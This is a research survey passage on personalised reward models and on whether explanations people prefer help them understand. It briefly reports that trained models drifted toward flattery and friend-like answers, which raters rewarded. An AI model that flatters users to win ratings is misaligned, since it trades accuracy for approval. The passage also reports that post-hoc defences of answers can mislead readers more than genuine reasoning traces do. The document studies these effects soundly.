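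P-DPO adds to this a short sequence of learned vectors for each user, ten in most of the experiments, which go in front of the prompt as if they were words. If the beginner's vectors make the plain vaccine answer 20 times as likely as before and the technical one a fifth as likely, then with $\beta$ at 0.5 the gap between their scores is 0.5 × ln(100), or 2.3. The predicted chance that he will pick the plain answer is then 91%.

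The training loss has two parts:

$$L = -\alpha \log P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x, u) - (1 - \alpha) \log P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x, u_0)$$

Training uses every recorded choice of $y_1$ over $y_2$ twice, once with the user's own vectors, $u$, and once with a generic set, $u_0$. The number $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two. The model learns what this user likes from the personal part and what to do for a user it hasn't seen before from the generic part.

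How users' vectors relate to one another depends on an assumption about how people differ. One version of P-DPO adds a personal offset for each user to a generic set of vectors, which assumes that people share a common core and vary individually from it. Another version gives each user a weighted blend of a few shared sets, much as PAL does. P-DPO can also use a written profile if the user has supplied one.

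A new user without a profile gets the generic vectors. These come from pooled choices, so in the example at the start they would favour the long explanation by 0.12, leaving 40% of newcomers 6 units worse off. PAL suggests starting newcomers at the average of existing users instead. With a weighted mix of scorers, that average would favour the short explanation by 1.2. Fitting people separately and then averaging can therefore give newcomers a better default than fitting everybody at once.

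Calculating the average requires the experts' gap of −6, but their choices hardly reveal it. An expert who makes the comparison 20 times has a 95% chance of never picking the long explanation, and someone with a gap of −60 would never pick it either. PReF penalizes large weights to keep such estimates down, so the size of the estimate would depend more on the penalty than on the expert's choices.

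### Descriptions in words

All the methods so far represent a person by numbers that the person couldn't read. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a written summary instead. In its method, PLUS, a language model writes a short description of a user from their past conversations, and a reward model uses that description and the prompt to score the answer.

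A language model can write such summaries without special training, but they tend to focus on the topics the user discussed. "Has asked about mRNA vaccines" doesn't help much with a question about tax. PLUS therefore trains the summariser by reinforcement learning. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model, given the summary, assigns to the user's actual choice. A probability of 80% gives a reward of −0.22, and 50% gives −0.69. PLUS alternates between training the summariser and the reward model, so each adapts to the other.

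A new user needs to provide only some past conversations, with or without ratings. The user can also read the summary and correct it, which no one can do with VPL's vector. But training rewards a summary for helping the scorer predict the user's choices, not for being true. If "likes a warm tone" predicts someone's choices, the summariser will write it, even if the person made those choices for other reasons.

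PLUS assumes that a short text can capture what matters about a person. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to fixed descriptions because what people want varies with the occasion. Someone may want a short answer while driving and a fuller, livelier one in casual conversation. The paper makes this criticism of SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' method, which infers a made-up persona from a user's past choices and uses it to build personal prompts and reward models.

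P-GenRM is a generative reward model. For each question, it reads some of the user's earlier choices and any preferences the user has stated. It then writes a new persona, a set of weighted criteria, and a score for each answer. For the beginner's vaccine question, it might give most of the weight to practical consequences.

The model first trains on examples of good evaluations. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the user's chosen answer higher, with an extra reward if an LLM judge finds that the evaluation covered the user's stated preferences. A final stage focuses on hard cases.

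To handle users who have little history, P-GenRM sorts people into groups and also uses the histories of each user's nearest neighbours. It scores an answer several times from the user's own history, scores it again from the neighbours' histories, and adds the two averages, so the neighbours count for as much as the user does. If the immunologist's own history gives the technical answer 8 and the plain one 5, but her neighbours' histories give 5 and 9, the plain answer wins by 14 to 13. Using neighbours makes the scores less noisy for a typical new user, but less accurate for anyone whose neighbours are a poor guide to their preferences.

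### A starting point made for adapting

Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), concentrates on the moment when a new user arrives. It follows a technique called MAML, which treats learning about each person as a separate small task and looks for settings from which a model can learn any of these tasks quickly. Write $\theta_0$ for the starting settings of the scorer, $L_u$ for its loss on a few of user $u$'s comparisons, and $L'_u$ for its loss on others by the same user. In its basic form, MAML takes one step of learning,

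$$\theta_u = \theta_0 - \eta \nabla L_u(\theta_0)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and chooses $\theta_0$ to make the total of $L'_u(\theta_u)$ over all users as small as possible.

The starting point is good if it leads to a good score after the step, so it doesn't have to describe an average person or any real one. When a newcomer makes a few comparisons, the scorer takes the same kind of step from there. This assumes that existing users are a fair sample of future ones, and that everyone's preferences can be reached from the starting point in a few steps.

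### How many comparisons a new user must make

Researchers have tested these methods with surprisingly few comparisons from each new user.

| Method | Comparisons per new user | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 2 to 8 | Simulated users who each judge by one quality, such as honesty |
| LoRe | 9 | Simulated users who each blend ten existing reward models |
| LoRe | About 4 | PRISM participants |
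| LoRe | 50 | Paid raters of summaries |
| PReF | 15 | 28 volunteers |
| PAL | 20 | Simulated users who prefer either longer or shorter summaries |

Most of the low comparison counts come from simulated people, who are easy to learn about. Dong and colleagues note that such users are perfectly consistent by construction. They also tend to come in a few distinct types. In the example of beginners and experts, one comparison would be almost enough to tell the two apart. Someone who picks the long explanation has a 99.8% probability of being a beginner, and someone who picks the short one has an 85% probability of being an expert.

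Real people don't fall into such neat groups. Judging by the ratings in PRISM, measuring one person's taste for length even moderately well would take about 65 conversations. Dong and colleagues allow for this by testing adaptation with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons. Choosing the comparisons well can reduce the number needed. PReF did as well with 15 comparisons it selected as with more than 40 random ones. But even well-chosen comparisons can only place a person along the differences that the method already models.

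### Goals, knowledge and style

The beginner may pick the plain vaccine answer for at least three reasons. He may want to know what will happen tomorrow, which is a goal. He may not know enough biology to follow the technical answer. Or he may just like short sentences. Suppose these reasons contribute $g$, $k$ and $s$ to the gap between the two scores. If any one of them is 3 and the other two are 0, he picks the plain answer 95% of the time.

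If plain answers are usually also practical and undemanding, more comparisons will give a more precise estimate of the sum $g + k + s$ but won't show how large each term is.

The reason for a preference matters once something changes, though it makes no difference when predicting the next choice of the same kind. A month after his injection, the man who wanted to know what to expect may be curious about how the vaccine worked, and would then prefer the technical answer. The man who didn't know the biology might prefer it after taking a course. The man who likes short sentences would still want the plain one. A scorer that had learned only "prefers plain answers" would treat all three alike.

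An immunologist's choices among answers about biology suggest that she likes technical language, but she is a beginner when she asks about mortgages. A fixed set of weights on shared scorers can handle this only if one of the scorers rewards technical language in biology but not in finance, and her comparisons cover both subjects. PAL's second version, PLUS and P-GenRM all let the question change how the user's traits apply. But if her comparisons cover only biology, their predictions about how she wants finance explained are still guesses.

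Comparisons can misrepresent even a simple preference. Li and colleagues simulated ten people rating summaries, three of whom always chose the shorter of two. A model trained with P-DPO learned to give those three an empty reply. The researchers had predicted this, and it is the correct conclusion under the Bradley–Terry rule, because someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. A real person who makes the same choices wants a short summary, but the data would show this only if that person had also rejected an empty one.

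Better pairs would separate some of the reasons. A developer could offer the beginner a plainly worded account of helper T cells and a jargon-filled list of side effects, so that he had to choose between his goal and his preferred style. Knowledge and style are harder to separate, since a reader who rejects jargon makes the same choice whether he dislikes it or can't understand it. The P-SOUPS dataset, which Dong and colleagues use, treats expertise, informativeness and style as separate dimensions, which is possible only because a language model produced the preferences from instructions that named the dimension.

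It would often be simpler to ask users directly. P-DPO's profiles, PLUS's editable summaries and P-GenRM's stated criteria could each store the answer to a question like "How much biology do you know?" Kirk and colleagues surveyed PRISM's returning participants and found them more favourable to methods that ask people for their preferences than to methods that infer them from chat history or demographics.

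## How well personalised scores predict what a person wants

A personalised score can improve on a pooled one only where people disagree with each other and each person chooses consistently. If everyone prefers the same answer, the pooled score already ranks it first. If a person's choices change from one day to the next, no score can predict them well. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled scorer's accuracy and a person's own consistency.

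Personalisation can improve predictions much more on some datasets than on others. Dong and colleagues looked at the five most active raters of a large collection of summaries. Each sided with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, and personalised scorers did little better than a pooled one. Gains were much larger for the simulated users in P-SOUPS. These users have opposite tastes by design, so they sided with the majority on only 51% to 59% of pairs, and a scorer trained for each user did much better than a pooled one. However, training on individual simulated users lowered some scorers' results on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

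### Tests with a known right answer

Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person. Each question comes with a list of about five things the person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these things and another that avoided them. A scorer is right if it rates the first answer higher.

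Gemini 3 Flash was also the best scorer, with 72.4% on the arts, 75.5% on society and 75.9% on lifestyle. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and InternLM2-7B, an ordinary reward model, got between 65% and 75%. All of them were given only the question and the two candidate answers, with no information about the person who asked. These results therefore measure how often the models prefer the answer that suits the asker without that information, rather than how well they adapt to a user.

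An answer that avoids what the asker wanted will sometimes seem evasive to anyone. Human annotators gave the rejected answers 4.5 to 4.6 out of 5 for relevance and 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness, and the other answers about 4.9 or more for both. Simple classifiers that used only style, such as sentence length and punctuation, could also tell the two kinds of answer apart 62% to 65% of the time. The reward models probably relied on more than wording, though, since they did about as well after a language model had paraphrased every answer.

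When given the asker's list, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time. This is expected, because the list defines the right answer, but it confirms that a scorer can easily tell the answers apart when it is given what the person wants. Inferring this from the person's history is harder. Adding ten items from the history to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. They did better when a separate model first used the history to predict the list, and were then often more accurate than they were with no history.

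Ma and colleagues also trained five scorers, including versions of VPL and PAL, which got only 49% to 68%. The test suited these scorers poorly because they had learned from a different dataset, Chatbot Arena, and had no written summary of the user in the main results. As *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) points out, the source of these questions includes each person's history but not their preferences, so a method that learns from a person's comparisons had none to learn from. Adding the summary helped in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter model but hurt in 10 of 15 cases with a 3-billion-parameter model. The low scores suggest that these scorers adapt poorly to people they know only through past questions, but they are weak evidence against personalised scorers in general.

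Other tests give the scorer a full profile of the user. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) created 288 simulated users by combining 18 sets of values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of style, such as brief and warm. GPT-4o wrote answers that took opposite sides on 24 topics, such as immigration and religion, in all 16 styles. Given a prompt with about 200 statements of a user's values and four about style, the best of six scorers picked the right answer just under 75% of the time.

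When the prompt contained only the statements that mattered for the question, the best models got more than 99% right. The researchers had kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under these conditions, so selection partly explains that figure. Still, the 25-point gap suggests that scorers can apply a relevant fact about a user but often fail to find it among 200 others.

The scorers also gave style too much weight, at least by the benchmark's standard. In some pairs, one answer shared the user's values but had the wrong style, while the other had the right style but opposed the user's values. When not told which mattered more, the scorers followed style more often than values, by 33 percentage points. The imbalance remained when the profile contained four statements about style and four about values.

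When a reward model scores information, it is doubtful that the right answer is the one that shares the user's values. A religious person who asks whether faith makes people happier may want to know what the evidence shows, even if it disappoints them. EVALUESTEER tests only whether a scorer can follow a user's profile, so a scorer with perfect results could still favour slanted answers.

### From ranking answers to writing them

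Developers want a score that leads an assistant to write better answers, and accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to that. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested personalised scores by letting them steer a policy as it wrote. A policy writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, their system took the policy's likeliest tokens and chose the token $v$ with the highest value of

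$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives the token, $r_u$ is the user's personal score, and $\lambda$ sets how much that score counts. The researchers then checked how often this combined score ranked people's preferred answers above the rejected ones, and compared the result with the accuracy of the reward model alone.

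They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On ratings of summaries, tau was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. Ignoring ties, the method with the more accurate reward model also guided the policy better in only 54% to 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29.

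Personalisation didn't improve accuracy on PRISM either. On the full test set of people who weren't in the training data, a pooled reward model got 64.5% of pairs right, while the best personalised method, PReF, got 62.7%.

Rezk and colleagues made a benchmark called Pref-LaMP to examine what the policies wrote. A model reads the abstract of a researcher's paper and writes a title, and the benchmark measures how many words that title shares with the researcher's real one. The table gives results for a policy with 7 billion parameters.

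| Method | Pairwise accuracy of reward model, % | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| LoRe's personal scores | 65.6 | 46.0 |
| Pooled scores | 85.0 | 46.0 |
| Relevant examples from the same author in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The pooled scorer was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRe, yet the titles generated with the two were equally close to the real ones. Examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model for policies with 3 billion parameters or more, but the best reward models worked better for smaller policies. The pooled scorer gave the titles it had helped to write higher scores than unguided titles 99.9% of the time, so a developer who relied on that figure would think the method had succeeded almost completely.

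Writing titles is a narrow task, and most of the words in a title depend on the paper's subject. The rejected titles came from other papers, so a pooled scorer could identify many of them without any information about the author's taste. Steering each token also requires a scorer to score unfinished text, which most reward models never see in training. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem, but Rezk and colleagues considered it too slow for personalised assistants.

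Ma and colleagues did use best-of-N sampling, with six general reward models each choosing among 16 complete answers, and found a similar mismatch. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate scorer on their benchmark, but the answers it chose ranked second by the askers' own criteria. The correlation between the models' rankings on these two measures was only 0.26, so steering unfinished text can't fully explain the mismatch.

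### Real people after two years

Kirk and colleagues ran PRISM-X in September 2025. Each of the 530 returning participants talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was a standard version of Meta's Llama. Another was further trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third used P-DPO to learn from the participant's own ratings as well. The last had a description of the participant in its prompt, with either demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations.

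| Model | Chosen as best first answer, % | Rating after the conversation, compared with standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual ratings | 31.8 | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Pooled ratings accounted for about three quarters of the gain in the last column. Individual ratings added only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Changes in people's wishes since 2023 are unlikely to explain the small gain from individual ratings, as 92% agreed that the description they wrote that year of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

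The description in the prompt made answers worse, whereas examples in the prompt had improved the titles in Pref-LaMP. These results are compatible, because a sample of someone's work may be a better guide than a list of facts about them. Length also explains much of why participants chose the model with a description less often. It wrote first answers averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the standard model and 355 for the two trained ones. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. After adjustment for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to pick the model with a description. Kirk and colleagues add that they used small models and simple prompts, so a leading assistant might make better use of a profile.

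The model trained with individual ratings still beat the standard one after this adjustment, so its advantage didn't come only from longer answers. But an LLM grader also scored both trained models higher than the others on ten-point scales, by about half a point for flattery and 0.6 points for acting like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait. Among answers of equal length, an extra point of flattery went with 2.3 more rating points, and an extra point of specific detail with 4.9. A scorer that predicts such ratings well will therefore give higher scores to flattery as well as to useful detail.

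Kirk and colleagues also ran the experiment with simulated participants, giving GPT-4o each person's profile and having it play that person. It ranked the four models in nearly the right order overall but predicted individuals' preferences poorly. When shown a participant's own conversations, it picked their favourite model 40.1% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A participant's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o also favoured whichever model appeared first.

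Researchers still develop personalised scorers on simulated people, which weakens much of the evidence for them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, tests its new method on three sets of simulated preferences, using reward models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. Agreement among LLM judges also doesn't show that they predict people's preferences. In a small sample of personalised prompts in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), LLM judges agreed with each other in 92% of comparisons without a tie, but people agreed with the judges in only 59% and with one another in 58%.

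### Answers that use a person's memories

Commercial assistants mostly personalise by storing facts about a user and adding some of them to the prompt. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this with 87 people, who collected questions and memories from their own ChatGPT accounts. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine of the person's memories and another without any. The participants then chose between the two answers. This is closer to the vaccine example than most tests, because the people judging the answers had asked the questions themselves.

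Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used their memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one that didn't in 41.9%, and rated the rest about equal. When the model was instructed to use memories wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answers with memories from Claude (48.1% against 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% against 34.9%), but preferred Gemini's answers without them (59.5% against 30.7%). The researchers had selected questions for which memories made a large difference to the answer, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

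Existing scorers chose answers with memories more often than participants did. Among 291 pairs for which participants called one answer much better, they preferred the answer with memories 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, as a judge, chose it 67% of the time, and the reward model Skywork-V2 chose it 81% of the time when it could see the memories. A scorer may reward a reference to the user's job whether or not the job is relevant to the question.

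The researchers then trained a scorer on the participants' choices. It compares two answers on 12 features, such as length, number of headings and whether the answer assumes too much about the user, and it uses the same weights for everyone. The researchers tested it on people whose choices they had not used in training.

| Scorer | Accuracy on clear preferences, % |
|---|---|
| Always choose the answer without memories | 55.0 |
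| Skywork-V2, with memories | 52.9 |
| Skywork-V2, without memories | 58.8 |
| LLM judge | 58.1 |
| LLM judge with a list of criteria | 59.6 |
| Trained scorer, without features about memory | 67.0 |
| Trained scorer, all features | 72.8 |

More than half of the improvement over the best existing scorer came from features unrelated to memory. The two features with the largest weights were the number of headings and relative length. Memory features added another 5.8 points, or about 17 pairs. The trained scorer had learned how people in general like an assistant to use what it knows about them, which is useful but different from learning what a particular person likes.

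*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found similar results using real conversations and recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human annotators judged the personalised answer to be no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, though LLM judges widely rated it as better. Some of the problems arose before the answer was written, when a model inferred facts about users from their conversations. For example, it might conclude from one translation request that someone was learning French. However, the annotators were not the users, so they may have missed benefits that only the users would notice.

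*UXBench Pro* (2026) also found mixed results. Answers that drew on a user profile won 45.2% of comparisons, or 49.9% when each group of users counted equally. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant whose answers improved for all five groups, winning 57% to 72% of the time. It was also the only one that didn't tend to write shorter answers when given a profile. As in PRISM-X, part of the apparent harm from personalisation may just be a dislike of shorter answers.

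### How often people agree with themselves

Ten participants in the memory study returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, and 73.9% of the time for the 46 pairs in which they had originally called one answer much better.

Such reversals limit the accuracy of any scorer, but the limit need not be 68%. If someone has a favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, two judgements of the same pair will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a scorer that always ranks the favourite higher will be right 80% of the time. If the person instead always makes the same choice in 36% of pairs and picks at random in the rest, two judgements will still match 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but even a perfect scorer will be right only 68% of the time.

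These are the two extremes if the judgements are independent, so the limit for all pairs lies between 68% and 80%. For clear preferences, the same calculation gives 74% to 85%. The trained scorer's 72.8% could therefore be close to the limit or 12 points below it. Ten people are too few to fix these limits precisely. But a scorer judged against what a real person happens to choose cannot reach the 98% or 99% that is possible on tests with a written list of right answers.

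Inconsistency also makes people's tastes look more different than they are. Two raters with identical tastes who each pick the option they prefer 80% of the time will agree on only 68% of pairs.

### Small differences or weak methods

Personal data adds little in most of these tests with real people. In the study of PRISM ratings described earlier, the most useful personal information added only 0.13 points. Either people want similar things from an answer, or the methods and data are too weak to find the differences.

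The best evidence for small differences comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their scorer is a weighted mix of shared scorers, like PReF and LoRe, but it splits each user's weights into two parts:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

All users share $\bar{w}$, while $\delta_u$ is specific to user $u$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero turns the personalised scorer into a pooled one, so any resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute.

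The researchers used data from 200 people in the dataset Community Alignment, half of whom had supplied at least 225 comparisons. Removing the personal part of the scorer caused no measurable drop in accuracy, even for the people with the most data. The overall change was less than a tenth of a percentage point. For people new to the scorer, learning personal weights from 5 to 50 comparisons was never more accurate than using the shared weights, and with only 5 comparisons it was 1.2 points less accurate. The shared weights were about 3 points more accurate than the general reward model the researchers had started from. In PRISM-X, too, most of the benefit came from learning what people have in common.

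Eldagla and colleagues also checked that their method could find personal differences where they existed. For simulated users with known tastes, a person's own weights were 40 points more accurate than someone else's. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so even PRISM's few ratings per person are enough to reveal a strong, simple preference. They also found that a bug in the data preparation code had made LoRe's published accuracies unreliable, which means some of the earlier optimism about personalised scorers was based on faulty results.

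This is strong evidence against large, stable differences that such a scorer can represent, but it doesn't rule out weaker ones. The scorer also uses the internal representation of a reward model that had learned general preferences, and that model may have discarded details that matter to only a few people. Each user has one fixed set of weights, so the scorer can miss tastes that change with the topic.

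There are also signs that the methods are too weak. Many of these tests used reward models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind current assistants. Size may help a little. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of one family of models on PRISM rose from 41.0% with 0.8 billion parameters to 49.5% with 27 billion, though the test had only 200 cases and these figures are not comparable with the pairwise accuracies above. A stronger sign is that scorers that have to infer what a user wants do much worse than scorers that are given this information, by more than 20 points in Personalized RewardBench and about 25 in EVALUESTEER. Both tests use artificial pairs that exaggerate the gap, but they show that a scorer can often compare answers well enough but lacks the right information about the person.

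The two explanations probably apply to different things. People do seem to differ in their lasting tastes in length, tone and format, but too little to change many choices, and collecting more ratings of the same kind is unlikely to help much. But what a person needs to find out depends on what they already know and are about to do, as with the two vaccine answers. Their past choices on other subjects contain little information about this, however good the method.

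A better experiment could separate real differences between people from each person's own inconsistency. Several people with the same question would judge the same pairs of sound answers, then judge them again a few days later. If two people disagreed with each other much more often than either changed their own judgment, their preferences would really differ. None of the studies of real people above measured both kinds of disagreement. The summary ratings show how often people disagree with each other but include no repeat judgments. The memory study includes repeats, but each participant judged answers to different questions.

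## Whether explanations people prefer help them understand and decide

Even if a scorer perfectly predicted which explanation a person would choose, it would not show whether that explanation helped them. The beginner may rate the plain vaccine answer highly because he feels he understands the vaccine after reading it. His understanding will be tested only later, perhaps when his arm still hurts on the second day, or when a friend warns him that the injection can give people the disease.

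### The feeling of understanding

People tend to accept an explanation when it feels right. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that this feeling is a kind of confidence, and that much of it comes from two well-documented biases, hindsight and overconfidence. In a study of hindsight, two psychologists asked people before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union how likely various outcomes were. Three to six months after the trip, 84% of them misremembered their estimates in a way that made the outcomes seem more predictable than they had judged them beforehand. Explanations benefit from the same bias because readers usually already know what happened. Overconfidence appeared in a 1977 experiment on common causes of death. When people put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time.

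False theories, like true ones, can produce a feeling of understanding. Trout's example in *Start Making Sense* is the medieval theory that foul air causes disease, which for a time satisfied people much as the germ theory does now. People can also learn without the feeling. After hearing certain speakers for several days, listeners recognise words faster in those voices without noticing that they have learned anything about them. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) describes experiments by Frank Keil and co-authors suggesting that ordinary people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things.

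In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) argues that people treat confusion as a signal to keep investigating and clarity as a signal to stop. A reader who finds an explanation clear is then less likely to discover what is wrong with it. Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling of clarity and check whether their theories make good predictions. Nguyen replies that this suits a research community with generations to get things right, but that people with limited time need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough.

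Relying on clarity is reasonable as long as clear things are usually true. Nguyen cites Reber and Unkelbach, who found that trusting ideas that are easy to process works better the more true statements a person encounters. Training on ratings could weaken the link between clarity and truth. If readers reward whatever makes a subject feel clear, the policy will learn to produce that feeling, and a true explanation will have an advantage only where readers can tell that it is true. Nguyen argues that manipulators can make a conspiracy theory feel clearer than the facts because they don't have to be accurate. Nguyen adds that the harm can also be unintended, as when institutional statistics oversimplify what they measure.

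Understanding is easier to test than the feeling of understanding might suggest. According to Nguyen, philosophers broadly agree that someone who understands a subject sees how its parts connect, and has a model of it that helps them make predictions, investigate further and categorise new cases. Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities are part of understanding or follow from it, but a researcher can test for them either way. For example, a researcher could test whether the beginner can predict how he will feel tomorrow, apply what he read to a different mRNA vaccine, and correct his friend.

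### Catching a wrong answer

Being able to correct mistakes is especially useful when an assistant may be wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus when they were right.

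Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answer. The other four each saw the answer with either R1's raw reasoning trace (the text it generated while working on the problem), a summary of the trace, a defence of the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the defences after R1 had answered, so they did not record how R1 reached its answers.

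| Shown with the answer | Explanation rated helpful, % | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Defence of the answer | 83.0 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Raw trace | 56.5 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |

Participants rated the defences highest and the raw traces lowest on whether they helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to prefer a defence written after the fact to the text R1 generated while reaching its answer.

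The evidence that the defences also misled people is much weaker. Palod and colleagues emphasise that people who read a defence accepted more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but the difference is only about four answers in a hundred. Readers of the defences also accepted more right answers, so they were somewhat more accurate overall. With about 200 judgements in each group, chance could account for any of the differences in accuracy. Explanations that argued both sides were the only kind that clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so they are worth testing on more people.

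*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 320 people predicted from short descriptions whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also read an explanation of it in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

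Accuracy was about the same in every condition, and only neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI's prediction. The increase was marginal for mildly persuasive explanations and tapered off for extremely persuasive ones. The researchers had expected more persuasion to make people rely more on the AI and become less accurate. People also took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations.

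Relying more on a fairly good model should make people a little more accurate. If the model is right 70% of the time, and people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. Marusich and colleagues saw no such gain, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. But a gain of 2 points would be hard to detect with 80 people in each condition. The experiment also didn't vary how much people liked the explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about preferences.

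### Learning something that lasts

An explanation can help someone solve one problem without making them better at the next. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could apply what they had learned without the explanation in front of them. Participants learned to locate a faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If any of eight gates could be faulty, a test that splits them evenly provides 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one gate from the other seven provides about 0.54. Participants then tried new circuits and two problems with a similar structure: finding a clog in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

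Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned only from practice with feedback. Another 62 also read explanations generated by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did about equally well on all three problems.

Scores from LLM judges would have predicted a different result. The judges had consistently rated explanations from the same automated system above simple hand-written ones, including hand-written ones that had taught people a game and a sorting method in earlier studies. The judges followed a version of MT-Bench's instructions, and their scores did not measure whether a learner could use the explanation. Because the ratings came from language models, the trial doesn't show whether the learners liked the explanations.

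The short expert explanations may have helped people who did well on their first problem. Among these 56 participants, those who had read the explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who had only practised. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of several exploratory comparisons. The longer, generated explanations gave this group no advantage, though groups of this size could miss a modest benefit. Ai and colleagues suspect that the generated explanations took more effort to follow than the task justified.

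### When liking and learning agree

The explanations people like are sometimes also the ones that help them. In the exam experiment, participants judged the answer correctly 64.0% of the time when they called a two-sided explanation helpful, and 50.9% of the time when they called it unhelpful. For the defences, the figures were 59.6% and 50.0%.

Raw traces showed the reverse pattern. Participants were right 55.8% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% when they didn't. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces seemed helpful but only 35.6% of the others. Most of these other answers were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning even to someone who gave it a low rating.

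These comparisons don't show that liking an explanation causes better or worse judgement. A participant who knows more physics, for example, may find an argument easier to follow and also be better at spotting a mistake. Still, the comparisons show that a developer can't simply assume a popular explanation is useful or mark it down for being popular.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which the form of help that most improved people's decisions received the worst ratings.

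### How much an explanation could help

Researchers can avoid ratings by choosing a decision and measuring how much an explanation improves it. Guo and colleagues develop this approach in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They first calculate how much an ideal reader, who makes the best possible use of the information in each case, would gain on average over the best uninformed choice. This is the most anyone could gain from the information. The calculation leaves out the explanation, which only repackages information the ideal reader has already used and is meant to help real readers get closer to that maximum.

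People may already decide almost as well as an ideal reader without the explanation. Guo and colleagues therefore also estimate how much of the value people's unaided decisions leave unused, by calculating how well an ideal reader could do from those decisions alone. A randomised experiment then measures how much the explanation improves people's decisions. If the unused value is small, no explanation could have helped much, but if it is large and people still don't improve, the problem is the explanation.

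Their medical example concerns whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that an ideal reader would score about 0.12 more per patient than someone who treated all patients alike, an improvement of roughly a quarter. They inferred the actual human decisions from radiology reports with a set of rules. Those decisions appeared to capture almost none of this improvement, though some of the apparent waste may come from the rules.

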